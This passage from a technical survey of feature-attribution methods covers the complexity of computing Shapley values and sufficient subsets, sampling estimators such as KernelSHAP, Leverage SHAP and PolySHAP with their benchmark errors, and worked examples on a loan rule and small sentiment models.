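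In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved the converse for independent features. If we can compute average outputs quickly, we can also compute the Shapley values quickly. The Shapley formula weights subsets only by their size, so we need just the total of v(S) for each size. To find these totals, we fix each feature at the instance's value with probability q and otherwise draw it as usual. The average output is then a weighted sum of the totals, with weights that depend on q. Repeating this with enough values of q gives linear equations that we can solve for the totals.

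In the loan example, we can compute income's score from the model's behaviour for high incomes alone, because a low income always leads to rejection. With a high income, the model approves anyone who has no debt or has a guarantor. Setting q to 0, 1/2 and 2/3 gives average outputs of 3/4, 15/16 and 35/36. Solving the three equations gives totals of 3/4 for the empty set, 2 for the two single features and 1 for the pair. We add these totals with weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, then halve the sum because half of all applicants have a high income. The result is 11/24, as before.

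The equivalence reduces the problem of computing Shapley values to the easier one of computing a model's average output. For linear regression, the average output is the output at the features' means. For a decision tree, it is the sum over the leaves of each leaf's output times the probability of reaching it. Both are quick to compute, so Shapley values are tractable for these models when features are independent. The same is true of ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees.

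Logistic regression is harder, even though it only adds up weighted features and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing its average output is #P-hard even when each feature is a fair coin flip. Given a list of whole numbers, they build a logistic model and use its average output to count the ways to split the list into two groups with equal sums. The result extends to neural networks with sigmoid units, because each unit is itself a logistic regression.

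The proof of this theorem relies on models with enormous weights, because counting equal splits is quick when the numbers are small. It therefore does not show that the scores are hard to compute for models with small weights. An analyst can also avoid the difficulty by explaining the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability. The model is then linear and the scores are trivial to compute, but they no longer measure each feature's contribution to the probability.

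### Logical circuits, and a case where approximation is hard

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct algorithm for a large family of yes-or-no classifiers. The algorithm takes a classifier written as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with two properties. The circuit is *decomposable* if the inputs to an AND gate never share a feature, and *deterministic* if two inputs to an OR gate are never true together. The bank's rule "income and (no debt or guarantor)" is not deterministic, because an applicant can have both a guarantor and no debt. Rewriting the bracket as "no debt, or debt and a guarantor" makes it deterministic.

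The algorithm works upwards from the features and stores the total of v(S) for each subset size at every gate. It can multiply averages at an AND gate because the two sides are independent, and add them at an OR gate because the two sides are never both true. In Arenas and colleagues' example, a conference accepts a paper that follows the guidelines and has either a deep theoretical result or both a new framework and nice applications. One accepted paper lacks only the theoretical result. If each feature is independently true with probability 1/2, following the guidelines scores 23/64, the framework and the applications score 15/64 each, and the missing result scores −9/64.

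Deterministic and decomposable circuits include decision trees as a special case and can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree. Computing Shapley values is #P-hard if only one of the two properties is required, because any circuit can be converted in polynomial time into an equivalent one with either property, and the problem is #P-hard for arbitrary circuits.

Arenas and colleagues also prove that Shapley values can be hard to approximate. They consider rules that accept an input if it meets every condition on at least one of several lists. The bank's program is such a rule, with the lists "high income and no debt" and "high income and a guarantor". A known randomised method can estimate how many inputs such a rule accepts, to within any chosen percentage, in polynomial time. No such method exists for the Shapley values, even if each list has at most two conditions and every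 condition requires a "yes". If the lists can be longer but every condition still requires a "yes", no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably determine which of two features has the lower Shapley value.

The approximation theorem concerns percentage error. Sampling can still keep the error below a fixed amount such as 0.001, which is 0.2% of a score of 0.5 but 1,000 times a score of 0.000001. However, sampling may rank two features in the wrong order if their scores differ by less than the error.

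### How the value function changes the difficulty

When features depend on one another, the conditional version is hard for almost any model. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that deciding whether a feature's Shapley value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard even when the model just outputs that feature and the other features are independent given its value. When a table of data serves as the distribution, one pass through the table gives the average output of any model, but computing the conditional Shapley values is #P-hard. The difficulty comes from the exponentially many subsets to condition on, so a simpler model doesn't help.

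Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extend this analysis to the baseline and marginal versions. Their main results are as follows:

| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional, independent features | Conditional, dependent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add tree outputs | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
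| Tree ensembles that classify by vote | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Recurrent networks with ReLU units | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The marginal results in the top row hold for independent features, tables of data and *hidden Markov models*, in which an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences each feature. Averaging the baseline or marginal scores over the whole population also takes polynomial time in all these settings.

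The proof for voting ensembles shows most clearly how voting differs from adding. It starts with a logical formula of m clauses, each mentioning three variables, and adds one extra feature. Each clause gets a small tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and the extra feature is "yes". Another m − 1 trees always vote 0, so 1 wins a majority of the 2m − 1 votes only if every clause tree votes 1. The instance is all ones and the baseline all zeros, so each subset of features corresponds to one way of setting the variables. The extra feature's Shapley value is positive exactly when some setting makes the formula true, and deciding whether such a setting exists is NP-hard.

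If the ensemble summed the trees' outputs, additivity would reduce the problem to single trees, but the majority threshold prevents this. An analyst can avoid the problem by explaining the sum before the threshold is applied, though this explains a different output, as switching to log-odds does.

Marzouk and colleagues again use voting power in their proof for neural networks. In a weighted vote, members have different numbers of votes, and a motion passes if it gets a fixed quota of votes. Deciding whether a given member can ever affect the result is already hard. A network can compute the result of such a vote, with members as features, so even the baseline version is intractable for networks in general.

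### Exact algorithms for trees

Trees allow exact calculation because we can go through the leaves instead of the subsets. Take a single baseline input. For one leaf, let A be the features on its path for which only the instance's value leads to the leaf, and B those for which only the baseline's value does. An altered input reaches the leaf exactly when the subset S contains all of A and none of B. (We can skip any leaf that requires a value neither input has.) If the leaf's output is w, counting orders of arrival gives each feature in A

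w × (|A| − 1)! |B|! / (|A| + |B|)!

and takes from each feature in B

w × |A|! (|B| − 1)! / (|A| + |B|)!.

Suppose the bank's program is a tree that tests income, then debt, then the guarantor. Two leaves approve the loan. The leaf for high income and no debt adds 1/2 each to income and the debt record. The leaf for high income, debt and a guarantor adds 1/6 each to income and the guarantor and subtracts 1/3 from the debt record. The totals are 2/3 for income, 1/6 for the debt record and 1/6 for the guarantor, the same as those computed from the full list of orders.

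Averaging these scores over the rows of a data table gives the exact marginal version, in which the absent features take their values together from the same row. For a tree with 500 leaves and a table of 1,000 rows, this takes half a million leaf calculations, regardless of the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm computes this version in polynomial time, according to Marzouk and colleagues.

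Lundberg and colleagues also described a procedure that they said computes the conditional average. When the tree tests an absent feature, the procedure follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample with six rows and two yes-or-no features, where the tree tests X₁ before X₂. Three rows have X₂ = 0, and two of these have X₁ = 0. If only X₂ = 0 is known, the correct conditional weights are 2/3 for X₁ = 0 and 1/3 for X₁ = 1. The procedure gives each a weight of 1/2, because it weights the branches at X₁ before it reaches the test on X₂.

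In this case the procedure gives the marginal answer, but if only X₁ = 0 is known, it gives the conditional one. The value function therefore depends on the order in which the tree tests the features, so two trees that make identical predictions can get different scores. Computing exact conditional values for every tree and table is #P-hard, so no correction could make the procedure do it in polynomial time.

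### The same questions for sufficient subsets

Testing a subset against a baseline takes one run of the model. The strict test is harder because every input that matches the instance on the subset must get the same prediction. For a neural network, searching for a counterexample is a *verification query*. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) cites results showing that these queries are NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but their solutions are easy to check. Here, a single counterexample proves that a subset is insufficient.

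The strict test is easy for some other models. For a decision tree, we check that the path to every leaf with a different prediction conflicts with the fixed values. For a monotone classifier such as the bank's program, we only need to run the model once, with the unfixed features set to their worst-case values.

Finding one minimal subset takes about n checks. The algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn, keeping a feature only if the remaining ones are insufficient without it. A single pass is enough because adding features to a strictly sufficient subset never makes it insufficient. Under the probabilistic test, adding a feature can make a sufficient subset insufficient. Suppose a model outputs 0 only when its first feature is "yes" and its second is "no", and both are "yes" in the instance being explained. If fair coin flips set the features that aren't fixed,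 the empty set keeps the prediction with probability 3/4, but fixing the first feature lowers this to 1/2, so the empty set passes a threshold of 0.7 and the larger set fails it.

The probabilistic test also involves counting. If a yes-or-no model outputs 1 for the instance and the features are independent, the probability that fixing S keeps the prediction is v(S) in the marginal version. Exact checks are therefore quick for trees and for deterministic, decomposable circuits, but can be #P-hard for general circuits. Sampling can estimate the probability, so approximate checks often take much less computation than strict ones.

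Finding the *smallest* sufficient subset can be hard even when checking whether a subset is sufficient takes only one run of the model. For example, a model might accept an application if it includes at least one document from each of several lists. For an applicant who submits everything, a sufficient subset must include a document from every list. Finding the fewest documents that do so is a standard NP-hard problem, although dropping documents one at a time quickly finds a minimal set. For a neural network, the checks are also hard.

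Listing every minimal sufficient subset can be impractical because there are too many. If a model outputs 1 when at least 11 of 21 features are "yes" and 0 otherwise, an instance with 21 yeses has 352,716 minimal sufficient subsets, one for each choice of 11 features. Its Shapley values from an all-"no" baseline are easy to compute, since symmetry gives every feature 1/21.

Neither kind of explanation is always easier to compute. For rules like the bank's, in which every condition requires a "yes", finding one minimal subset for an accepted input takes at most n runs, but the fair-coin Shapley values are hard to approximate even to within a percentage of their true values. For ensembles that add tree outputs, marginal Shapley values are tractable but minimal subsets are hard to find. The trees built from logical clauses can produce a total of m only if the formula can be true, so checking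 whether the output always stays below m is as hard as solving the formula.

### Consequences for practice

A hardness theorem means that no fast algorithm works for every model in a class, but a particular model may still be easy to explain exactly. The networks in these proofs encode voting games or logic puzzles, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce such networks. Exact computation can also be feasible when there are few features. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, so an analyst can compute baseline Shapley values exactly for any model that runs quickly.

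The theorems explain why software for large models so often changes the problem, whether by assuming independence, explaining a different output or replacing exact values with estimates. Marques-Silva and colleagues doubt that strict checks will scale to highly complex models, particularly when a score requires a very large number of checks. They instead test whether a subset is sufficient by looking for a counterexample only among the rows of a sample of inputs. The time for one check is proportional to the number of rows times the number of features. The answer is exact for the sample but may be wrong for the model. If no applicant in the bank's records has a high income, a debt and no guarantor, this check will find that a high income alone is enough for a loan, even if the model would refuse such an applicant.

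## How large the approximation error is

Software that cannot compute exact Shapley values estimates them from a sample of subsets. Its scores can differ from the ones an analyst wants because it sampled too few subsets, had too little data to estimate v(S) accurately, or used a different value function from the one the analyst intended. More computation and data reduce the first two errors but not the third.

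### Errors that shrink and a mismatch that does not

*Subset error* comes from evaluating only some of the 2^n subsets. With enough time, an analyst can evaluate them all and remove it.

*Background error* affects v(S) itself. In the marginal version, v(S) is an average over a population, which software usually replaces with a limited number of background records. Suppose the software uses 50 random records to represent the loan applicants whose features are fair coin flips. The bank approves 3/8 of all possible forms, but the approval rate among 50 records has a standard error of about 0.07. The scores for the approved applicant must add up to 1 minus the approval rate among the records, so their total, which should be 5/8, will typically be wrong by about 0.07 even if the software evaluates every subset. With 1,000 records, the typical error is about 0.015.

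Sampling more subsets reduces estimation error but not the error from using the wrong value function. If an analyst wants the gold card's conditional score of 7/32 but runs KernelSHAP, which estimates the marginal score, her estimate will get closer to 0 as she samples more subsets.

### Permutation sampling and its guarantee

The simplest estimator, *permutation sampling*, draws M orders of the features at random instead of using all n! of them. For each order, it adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes v. It then averages each feature's changes over the M orders.

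Each order takes about n evaluations. Its credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates satisfy the efficiency axiom after any number of orders. In the loan example with a baseline of zeros, income gets a credit of 1 in four of the six orders and 0 in the other two, so a single order never gives income's Shapley value, 2/3. The standard deviation of one credit is 0.47, and the standard error of the average over M orders is 0.47/√M, which is 0.047 after 100 orders and 0.0047 after 10,000.

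Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee without knowing this standard deviation. Suppose every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, as it must if v lies between 0 and 1. Let X be a feature's credit in one random order and φ its Shapley value. For any t > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(average credit − φ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tMε) × (mean of e^(t(X − φ)))^M.

Because X stays within an interval of width 2, the mean on the right is at most e^(t²/2), a result known as Hoeffding's lemma. The whole bound is then at most e^(M(t²/2 − tε)). The best choice is t = ε, which gives e^(−Mε²/2). Counting underestimates as well doubles this, and adding up the failure chances of all n features multiplies it by n:

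P(some score is wrong by ε or more) ≤ 2n e^(−Mε²/2).

To keep this below δ, we need

M ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

For 20 features, an error of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, M is 20,000 × ln 800, or about 134,000 orders. Sampling them requires 2.7 million evaluations, while evaluating every subset requires only 1,048,576 and leaves no error from sampling subsets.

This is a worst-case bound, and most models need far fewer orders. It allows for a feature whose contributions are equally likely to be −1 or 1. If the standard deviation of the contributions is 0.1, the normal approximation gives about 900 orders, or 18,000 evaluations, for the same accuracy on all 20 features. For a monotone model, the contributions lie between 0 and 1, and the bound falls to a quarter. The number of orders grows slowly with the number of features. For 100 features, the bound is about 166,000 orders, or 17 million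 evaluations, whereas full enumeration would take about 10^30 evaluations.

### KernelSHAP as a regression

Permutation sampling uses each evaluation for at most two features, the one that has just arrived and the next one. KernelSHAP uses each evaluation for every feature. It looks for numbers x(i) that add up to v(N) − v(∅) and minimise

Σ w(S) × ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ x(i) )²,

where the inner sum runs over the features in S and the outer sum over every subset except the empty and the full one. The *kernel* is

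w(S) = 1 / ( C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ),

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The method therefore fits an additive model to the game, with the largest weights on very small and very large subsets. If the sum includes every subset, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

In the loan example, all six subsets have the same weight, 1/6. If income's score is x and each of the other two scores is y, then x + 2y = 1. The squared misfits are x² for {a}, y² each for {b}, {c}, {a, b} and {a, c}, and 4y² for {b, c}. With x + 2y = 1, their sum x² + 8y² is smallest at x = 2/3 and y = 1/6.

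In practice KernelSHAP solves the same problem with a random sample of subsets. Suppose it can afford only four of the six and takes them in pairs, each subset together with its complement:

| Subsets in the sample | Income | No debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b, c}, {b}, {a, c} | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| {a}, {b, c}, {c}, {a, b} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| {b}, {a, c}, {c}, {a, b} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

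The bank that adds 2/3 of a point for high income and 1/6 for each other feature also has Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but for this bank every row of the table gives them exactly. The additive model fits this game perfectly, so it doesn't matter which subsets the software draws. The original loan program isn't additive, so different samples give different fits.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, measure the approximation error with γ, the weighted squared error of the best additive model divided by a weighted measure of how much the Shapley values differ from one another. γ equals 0 for the additive bank and 2 for the loan program. In their experiments, every regression-based estimator became less accurate as γ rose.

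### Why complementary pairs help

Most good estimators evaluate the complement of every subset they draw, a technique called *paired sampling*. To see why it helps, take any order of the features and its reverse. If feature i joins S in one, it joins everything outside S in the other. The average of its two contributions depends only on the differences

( v(S) − v(N∖S) ) / 2,

where N∖S is the complement of S. This is the *odd* part of the game. The *even* part, ( v(S) + v(N∖S) ) / 2, has no influence on any Shapley value, though it can add a great deal of noise to an estimate.

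For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when two yes-or-no features agree and 0 otherwise, and both features are "yes" in the instance and "no" in the baseline. Starting from the baseline, switching either feature to "yes" changes the output from 1 to 0, and switching the other changes it back. Both Shapley values are 0, but a single order gives the first feature switched −1 and the second +1. Averaging the results from an order and its reverse gives the exact values.

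Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives the same scores as it would if the regression also included a term for every pair of features, provided that the sample is large enough to fit those terms. With such a sample, it is therefore exact for any game without interactions among three or more features. The loan program has an interaction among all three of its features, which is why the paired samples in the table still gave wrong scores. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) extended the result in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, showing that with paired sampling, adding all fourth-order interactions to a third-order model does not change the scores, and that the same holds for each later step from an odd order to the next even one.

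With pairing, 1,000 evaluations provide only 500 independent draws. Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove in *Adalina* that pairing still lowers the mean squared error of a simpler, unbiased variant of KernelSHAP whenever v(S) × v(N∖S) is positive on average. A model that outputs probabilities will almost always meet this condition, but a model whose outputs can be negative may not.

### Which subsets to sample

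KernelSHAP traditionally draws subsets with probabilities proportional to the kernel. Musco and Witter describe this as a heuristic and sample by *leverage scores* instead, a standard measure in regression of how much information a row of data adds beyond the other rows. The regression has 2^n − 2 rows, one for each nonempty proper subset, which is too many to score one by one, but they prove that the leverage score of a subset S is 1/C(n, |S|). Every subset size therefore has the same total probability, so the software can pick a size at random from 1 to n − 1 and then a random subset of that size.

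With 20 features, the traditional rule draws subsets of size 1 or 19 about 30 per cent of the time, and leverage sampling draws them about 11 per cent of the time. The regression weights correct for this difference, so both methods approach the same Shapley values.

The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, comes with a guarantee. With a number of evaluations of order

n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ),

the weighted squared misfit of the estimated scores is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible misfit, with probability 1 − δ. Musco and Witter then show that the squared error of the scores, added up over the features, is at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values. An additive game gives γ = 0 and no error at all.

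The theorem gives the number of evaluations only up to a constant factor, so an analyst can't use it to calculate how many she needs for a particular model. It also bounds the error over the whole list of scores, so a feature with a tiny score can still have a large percentage error, as the hardness of approximating individual scores would suggest. The version in their experiments fixes the number of subsets of each size in advance, and they have not yet proved that the theorem covers it. Chen and colleagues have since proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too.

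The term n/(εδ) also grows quickly as δ shrinks, increasing fivefold when the confidence level rises from 95 to 99 per cent. Li and colleagues avoid this rapid growth for their unbiased estimator. They treat the errors in all the scores as one vector instead of adding up separate failure probabilities, and obtain a bound of order (n/ε²) log(1/δ), where ε now limits the length of that vector. For 20 features and outputs between 0 and 1, their formula guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, a root-mean-square error below 0.01 across the features after about 230,000 evaluations. This guarantee is weaker than an error below 0.01 for every feature, but it requires less than a quarter of the evaluations needed for full enumeration.

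Li and colleagues also identify an avoidable source of error. The mean squared error of such estimators grows with the average of v(S)², so subtracting a constant from v can reduce the error without changing any Shapley value. If a model's outputs all lie between 0.85 and 0.95, subtracting 0.9 reduces that average from about 0.81 to at most 0.0025. The Adalina algorithm estimates the constant to subtract while it samples. They prove that this lowers the error and that the algorithm's memory use grows only linearly with the number of features.

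### What the benchmarks measured

To measure subset error, researchers need models whose exact Shapley values they can compute. Musco and Witter used ensembles of 100 decision trees with a maximum depth of 4, trained on eight datasets from the SHAP library. They gave each estimator ten evaluations per feature and ran it 100 times. The table gives the median length of the error vector as a percentage of the length of the exact score vector. Musco and Witter report the square of this ratio.

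| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | SHAP library's KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 13% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Diabetes | 15% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| Adult | 20% | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| Correlated | 20% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Independent | 14% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| NHANES | 19% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Communities | 30% | 13% | 9.6% |

The eighth dataset, Iris, has so few features that the budget covered every subset, so both improved methods were exact up to rounding. The library's version already uses paired sampling and avoids drawing the same subset twice. These improvements matter more than the sampling probabilities. Pairing alone reduced the squared error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more at every sample size. The headline 50 per cent reduction compared with the library's version is also in squared error, so the typical error falls by only about 30 per cent.

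PolySHAP reduces the error by adding interactions to the regression. With 14 features, a model with all interactions of up to three features has 469 terms, and a few thousand evaluations are enough to fit it. With 101 features, there are 166,650 three-way interactions alone. Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 games with between 8 and 101 features, explaining 30 predictions in each. Third-order PolySHAP was the most accurate method on five of the smaller tabular games. With 60 features or more, it could include only a small share of the three-way interactions, and the gains were modest.

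The tabular part of that test used the branch-weighting procedure for trees, to which Van den Broeck and colleagues gave a counterexample. The counterexample doesn't invalidate the comparison, because the estimators and the exact algorithm used the same value function. But a low error in the benchmark doesn't show whether the value function was a good choice.

OddSHAP, the method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, fits an ensemble of trees to the sampled values of v, uses the trees to find the odd interactions that seem strongest, and then runs a regression with only those terms. The following table shows typical errors per feature, again as square roots of the reported figures, with about 100 evaluations per feature. Units differ between columns, so errors can be compared only within a column.

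| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 tokens | Vision transformer, 16 patches | Cancer, 30 features | NHANES, 79 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0088 | 0.0059 | 0.0057 | 0.025 |
| Third-order PolySHAP | 0.0089 | 0.0062 | 0.0063 | not run |
| RegressionMSR | 0.0056 | 0.0032 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| OddSHAP | 0.0068 | 0.0036 | 0.0020 | 0.0076 |
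| FFD-RD | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.0008 | not run |

RegressionMSR also fits trees to the sampled values but corrects the trees' errors by sampling. FFD-RD uses a fixed design that assumes no interactions among five or more features.

The DistilBERT column gives results for a small language model from 2019, trained here to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The features are the 14 tokens of an excerpt. An excerpt has 16,384 subsets, so Fumagalli and colleagues could compute the exact scores by brute force and compare them with estimates from 1,440 evaluations. FFD-RD was the best method on the cancer trees and the worst in the table on both neural networks. The researchers attribute this difference to higher-order interactions, which are negligible in the tree models but strong in the networks. Low errors on tree models are therefore weak evidence that errors will be low on language models. The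 test also doesn't show how accurate the estimators would be on inputs of thousands of tokens, where nobody can compute the exact scores by brute force.

This benchmark does not measure the error in v(S) that comes from using few background records. For the tabular models, the estimators and the exact algorithm used the same 50 records, so any such error affected both equally.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, explain these differences with one formula. For a large class of estimators with m evaluations, the mean squared error of a feature's score is approximately

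(1/m) × Var[ ρ(S)/q(S) × ( v(S) − h(S) ) ],

where ρ(S) is the weight of v(S) in the feature's Shapley value, q(S) is the probability of drawing S, and h is the estimator's stand-in for the game. KernelSHAP's stand-in is the best additive model, and PolySHAP's also includes interactions. Methods that average the raw values use h = 0. A better stand-in lowers the error, and so does drawing more subsets of the sizes where the stand-in fits badly.

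Liu and colleagues' estimator, EASE, does both. It uses 20 per cent of its evaluations on a pilot sample to learn where the misfit is large, then adjusts the probabilities. In artificial games with 40 players and many complex interactions, EASE beat RegressionMSR and PolySHAP even when it used the same kind of stand-in as they did, though each comparison rests on ten runs of a single game. The advantage over RegressionMSR narrowed as the games became simpler. On four real feature-attribution tasks, EASE had the lowest error over most of the range up to 200 evaluations per feature, with a clear lead on image patches and a small one on tabular data. Liu and colleagues don't list OddSHAP among the methods compared in their artificial games, so it is unclear which of these recent methods is the most accurate.

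### Confidence intervals and close rankings

Permutation sampling makes confidence intervals easy to compute because the credits from different orders are independent. An approximate 95 per cent interval is the average credit plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For income in the loan example, 100 orders typically give 2/3 ± 0.09. Intervals that hold for 20 features at once use about 3.02 instead of 1.96.

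A regression has no separate credits to average, so one way to estimate its error is to run the estimator on several independent batches of subsets and use the spread of the results. Liu and colleagues' formula supports this for large samples, where the error behaves like an average of independent terms.

Such intervals cover only subset error. If every batch uses the same 50 background records, their estimates can agree closely and all be wrong. Drawing a fresh record for each order includes background error in the spread, if there are enough records to draw from. Even then, the intervals can't be used to detect that the software used the wrong value function.

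To rank two features, an analyst needs an interval for the difference between their scores. She should calculate the difference within each order and then average, because the credits in an order add up to a fixed total and so aren't independent. For income and the debt record, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.76, whereas treating the credits as independent would give 0.60. The true gap is 1/2, so 100 orders are easily enough to separate the two features.

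Telling close scores apart takes many more sampled orders. If the difference between two features' contributions has a standard deviation of 0.5 per order, detecting a gap of 0.01 between their scores takes about 10,000 orders, and a gap of 0.001 takes about a million. The debt record and the guarantor have equal scores, so any difference in their sampled ranking is due to chance.

The DistilBERT errors in the table are large enough to change how tokens are ranked. If two tokens' true scores differ by 0.02 and the errors are normal and independent, permutation sampling would put the tokens in the wrong order about 28 per cent of the time, Leverage SHAP about 5 per cent and OddSHAP about 2 per cent. A list of the most important words may therefore be reliable at the top, where gaps between scores are often large, and close to arbitrary further down.

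### The SHAP tool against exact values

The benchmarks above compare estimators with exact scores for the same game. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) instead tested the public SHAP software against their own exact calculation and got a much worse result. They trained decision trees on six datasets with yes-or-no features and computed exact Shapley values for every possible input, treating all inputs as equally likely. They then drew inputs uniformly at random to make a dataset for SHAP, so that both calculations would use the same assumption.

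SHAP's scores never matched the exact Shapley values, so Huang and Marques-Silva compared feature rankings instead, counting the pairs of features that SHAP put in the wrong order.

| Dataset | Pairs of features | Inputs | No wrong pairs | At most 4 wrong | At most 12 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 15 | 64 | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| mux6 | 15 | 64 | 50 | 64 | 64 |
| xd6 | 36 | 512 | 0 | 64 | 434 |
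| threeOf9 | 36 | 512 | 63 | 452 | 512 |
| mofn_3_7_10 | 45 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 944 |
| parity5+5 | 45 | 1,024 | 0 | 301 | 1,016 |
| Total | | 3,200 | 113 | 941 | 3,034 |

SHAP ranked all the features correctly for only 113 of the 3,200 inputs, or 3.5 per cent. Its orders were still much better than random ones, which would get half the pairs wrong on average, or 18 pairs for nine features and 22.5 for ten. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that SHAP is a flawed measure of feature importance.

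Subset error probably doesn't explain the gap, because the largest models have only ten features, and all 1,024 subsets can be evaluated. In Musco and Witter's tests, the SHAP library's KernelSHAP was exact up to rounding once its budget covered every subset. The choice between the marginal and conditional versions can't explain the gap either, because they agree when features are independent, as they are under a uniform distribution.

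Background error is more plausible, because a random sample of inputs is only approximately uniform, and a small one could shift the scores enough to swap the ranks of features with similar scores. A mismatch is also possible, because Huang and Marques-Silva describe the tool only as the public SHAP package, which contains several algorithms. One that weights a tree's branches by its original training data, for instance, would explain a different game from the one they solved exactly.

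Ties may account for some of the wrong pairs. Several of these datasets come from rules in which features are interchangeable, such as "at least three of these seven". A tree that has learned such a rule well gives many features equal or nearly equal exact scores, so a tiny numerical difference can change their order. The counts ignore how far apart the scores in each wrong pair were, so a harmless swap of nearly equal features counts the same as a serious mistake.

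Rerunning the comparison with every possible input as background data and every subset evaluated would largely settle what caused the gap. With ten features, each explanation would take about a million runs of a small decision tree. If the gap disappeared, limited background data or sampling caused it. If it remained, the software and the exact algorithm compute different things.

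## Hand-written models whose reasoning is known

We can compute both kinds of explanation exactly for a short hand-written program and compare them with the program itself. Any disagreement cannot be due to sampling or faulty software. Camburu and colleagues do this with small sentiment models that score a film or beer review from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The features are the words of the review, and a masked word counts as neutral. They treat scores at least 0.1 apart as different.

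### How "nice" overtakes "very"

The first model gives a film review a score of 0.9 if it contains "very good". Otherwise, the score is 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains neither.

"The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7. Adding "nice" before "good" raises the score by 0.7, and adding it after "good" raises it by 0.1, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Adding "good" raises the score by 0.6 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The only minimal sufficient subset is {nice}. "Good" alone scores 0.6, which is just outside the tolerance around 0.7, so a slightly looser tolerance would make {good} a second minimal sufficient subset.

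"The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9. Three words matter here, and each is equally likely to arrive first, second or last, so its Shapley value is the plain average of what it adds in each position:

| Word | Added first | Added second, on average | Added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.417 |
| nice | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.367 |
| very | 0 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.117 |

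(The paper prints the last value as 0.116.) The only minimal sufficient subset is {good, very}, which leaves out "nice" even though "nice" gets more than three times the credit of "very".

The last two columns of contributions explain the reversal. In the complete review, removing "nice" changes nothing, while removing "very" lowers the score to 0.7. But the Shapley value also averages over shorter versions of the review, where "nice" is often the best word present and "very" has no effect without "good".

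*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a subset *necessary* if removing it returns the output to roughly its baseline value. The sufficient subset {good, very} is not necessary, because removing it leaves "nice", which still scores 0.7. The smallest necessary subset is {good, nice}, because removing it leaves only "very", which scores 0.

The paper combines the two requirements by looking for a small subset S that minimises

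α × |v(N) − v(S)| + (1 − α) × |v(N∖S) − v(∅)|,

where N∖S contains the words outside S, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much sufficiency matters relative to necessity. For {good, very} this comes to 0.7 × (1 − α), and for {good, nice} to 0.2 × α. The second pair is better whenever α is below 7/9, which includes equal weighting. It also consists of the two words with the highest Shapley values. An analyst who asks only for sufficiency would never see it.

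### Interchangeable words

The beer models have more elaborate rules. The rules cover three aspects of a beer (taste, smell and appearance) and six sentiment words: "amazing" (1), "good" and "refreshing" (0.6 each), "peculiar" (−0.3), "bad" (−0.6) and "horrible" (−1). Each sentiment word applies to the nearest aspect word. If several sentiment words of the same sign apply to one aspect, the strongest sets its score. If their signs differ, the model adds their values and limits the sum to between −1 and 1. One model outputs the score for taste, one the score for smell, and one the sum over all three aspects, again limited to between −1 and 1.

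The taste model gives "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6. This score requires "Tastes" and either "good" or "refreshing", so this is the loan example with every value multiplied by 0.6. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 each for "good" and "refreshing", and the minimal subsets are {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing}.

As with the loan, only the subsets show that either of the two lesser features is enough when combined with "Tastes". But many explainers return only one subset, and a user who saw only {Tastes, good} would conclude that "refreshing" had no role. Carter and colleagues' procedure can return several subsets, but they can't overlap, so it can't return both {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing}.

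The film review with "good" and "nice" has a similar ambiguity, because a model that added 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" would have the same Shapley values. Only the minimal subset shows that "nice" is enough.

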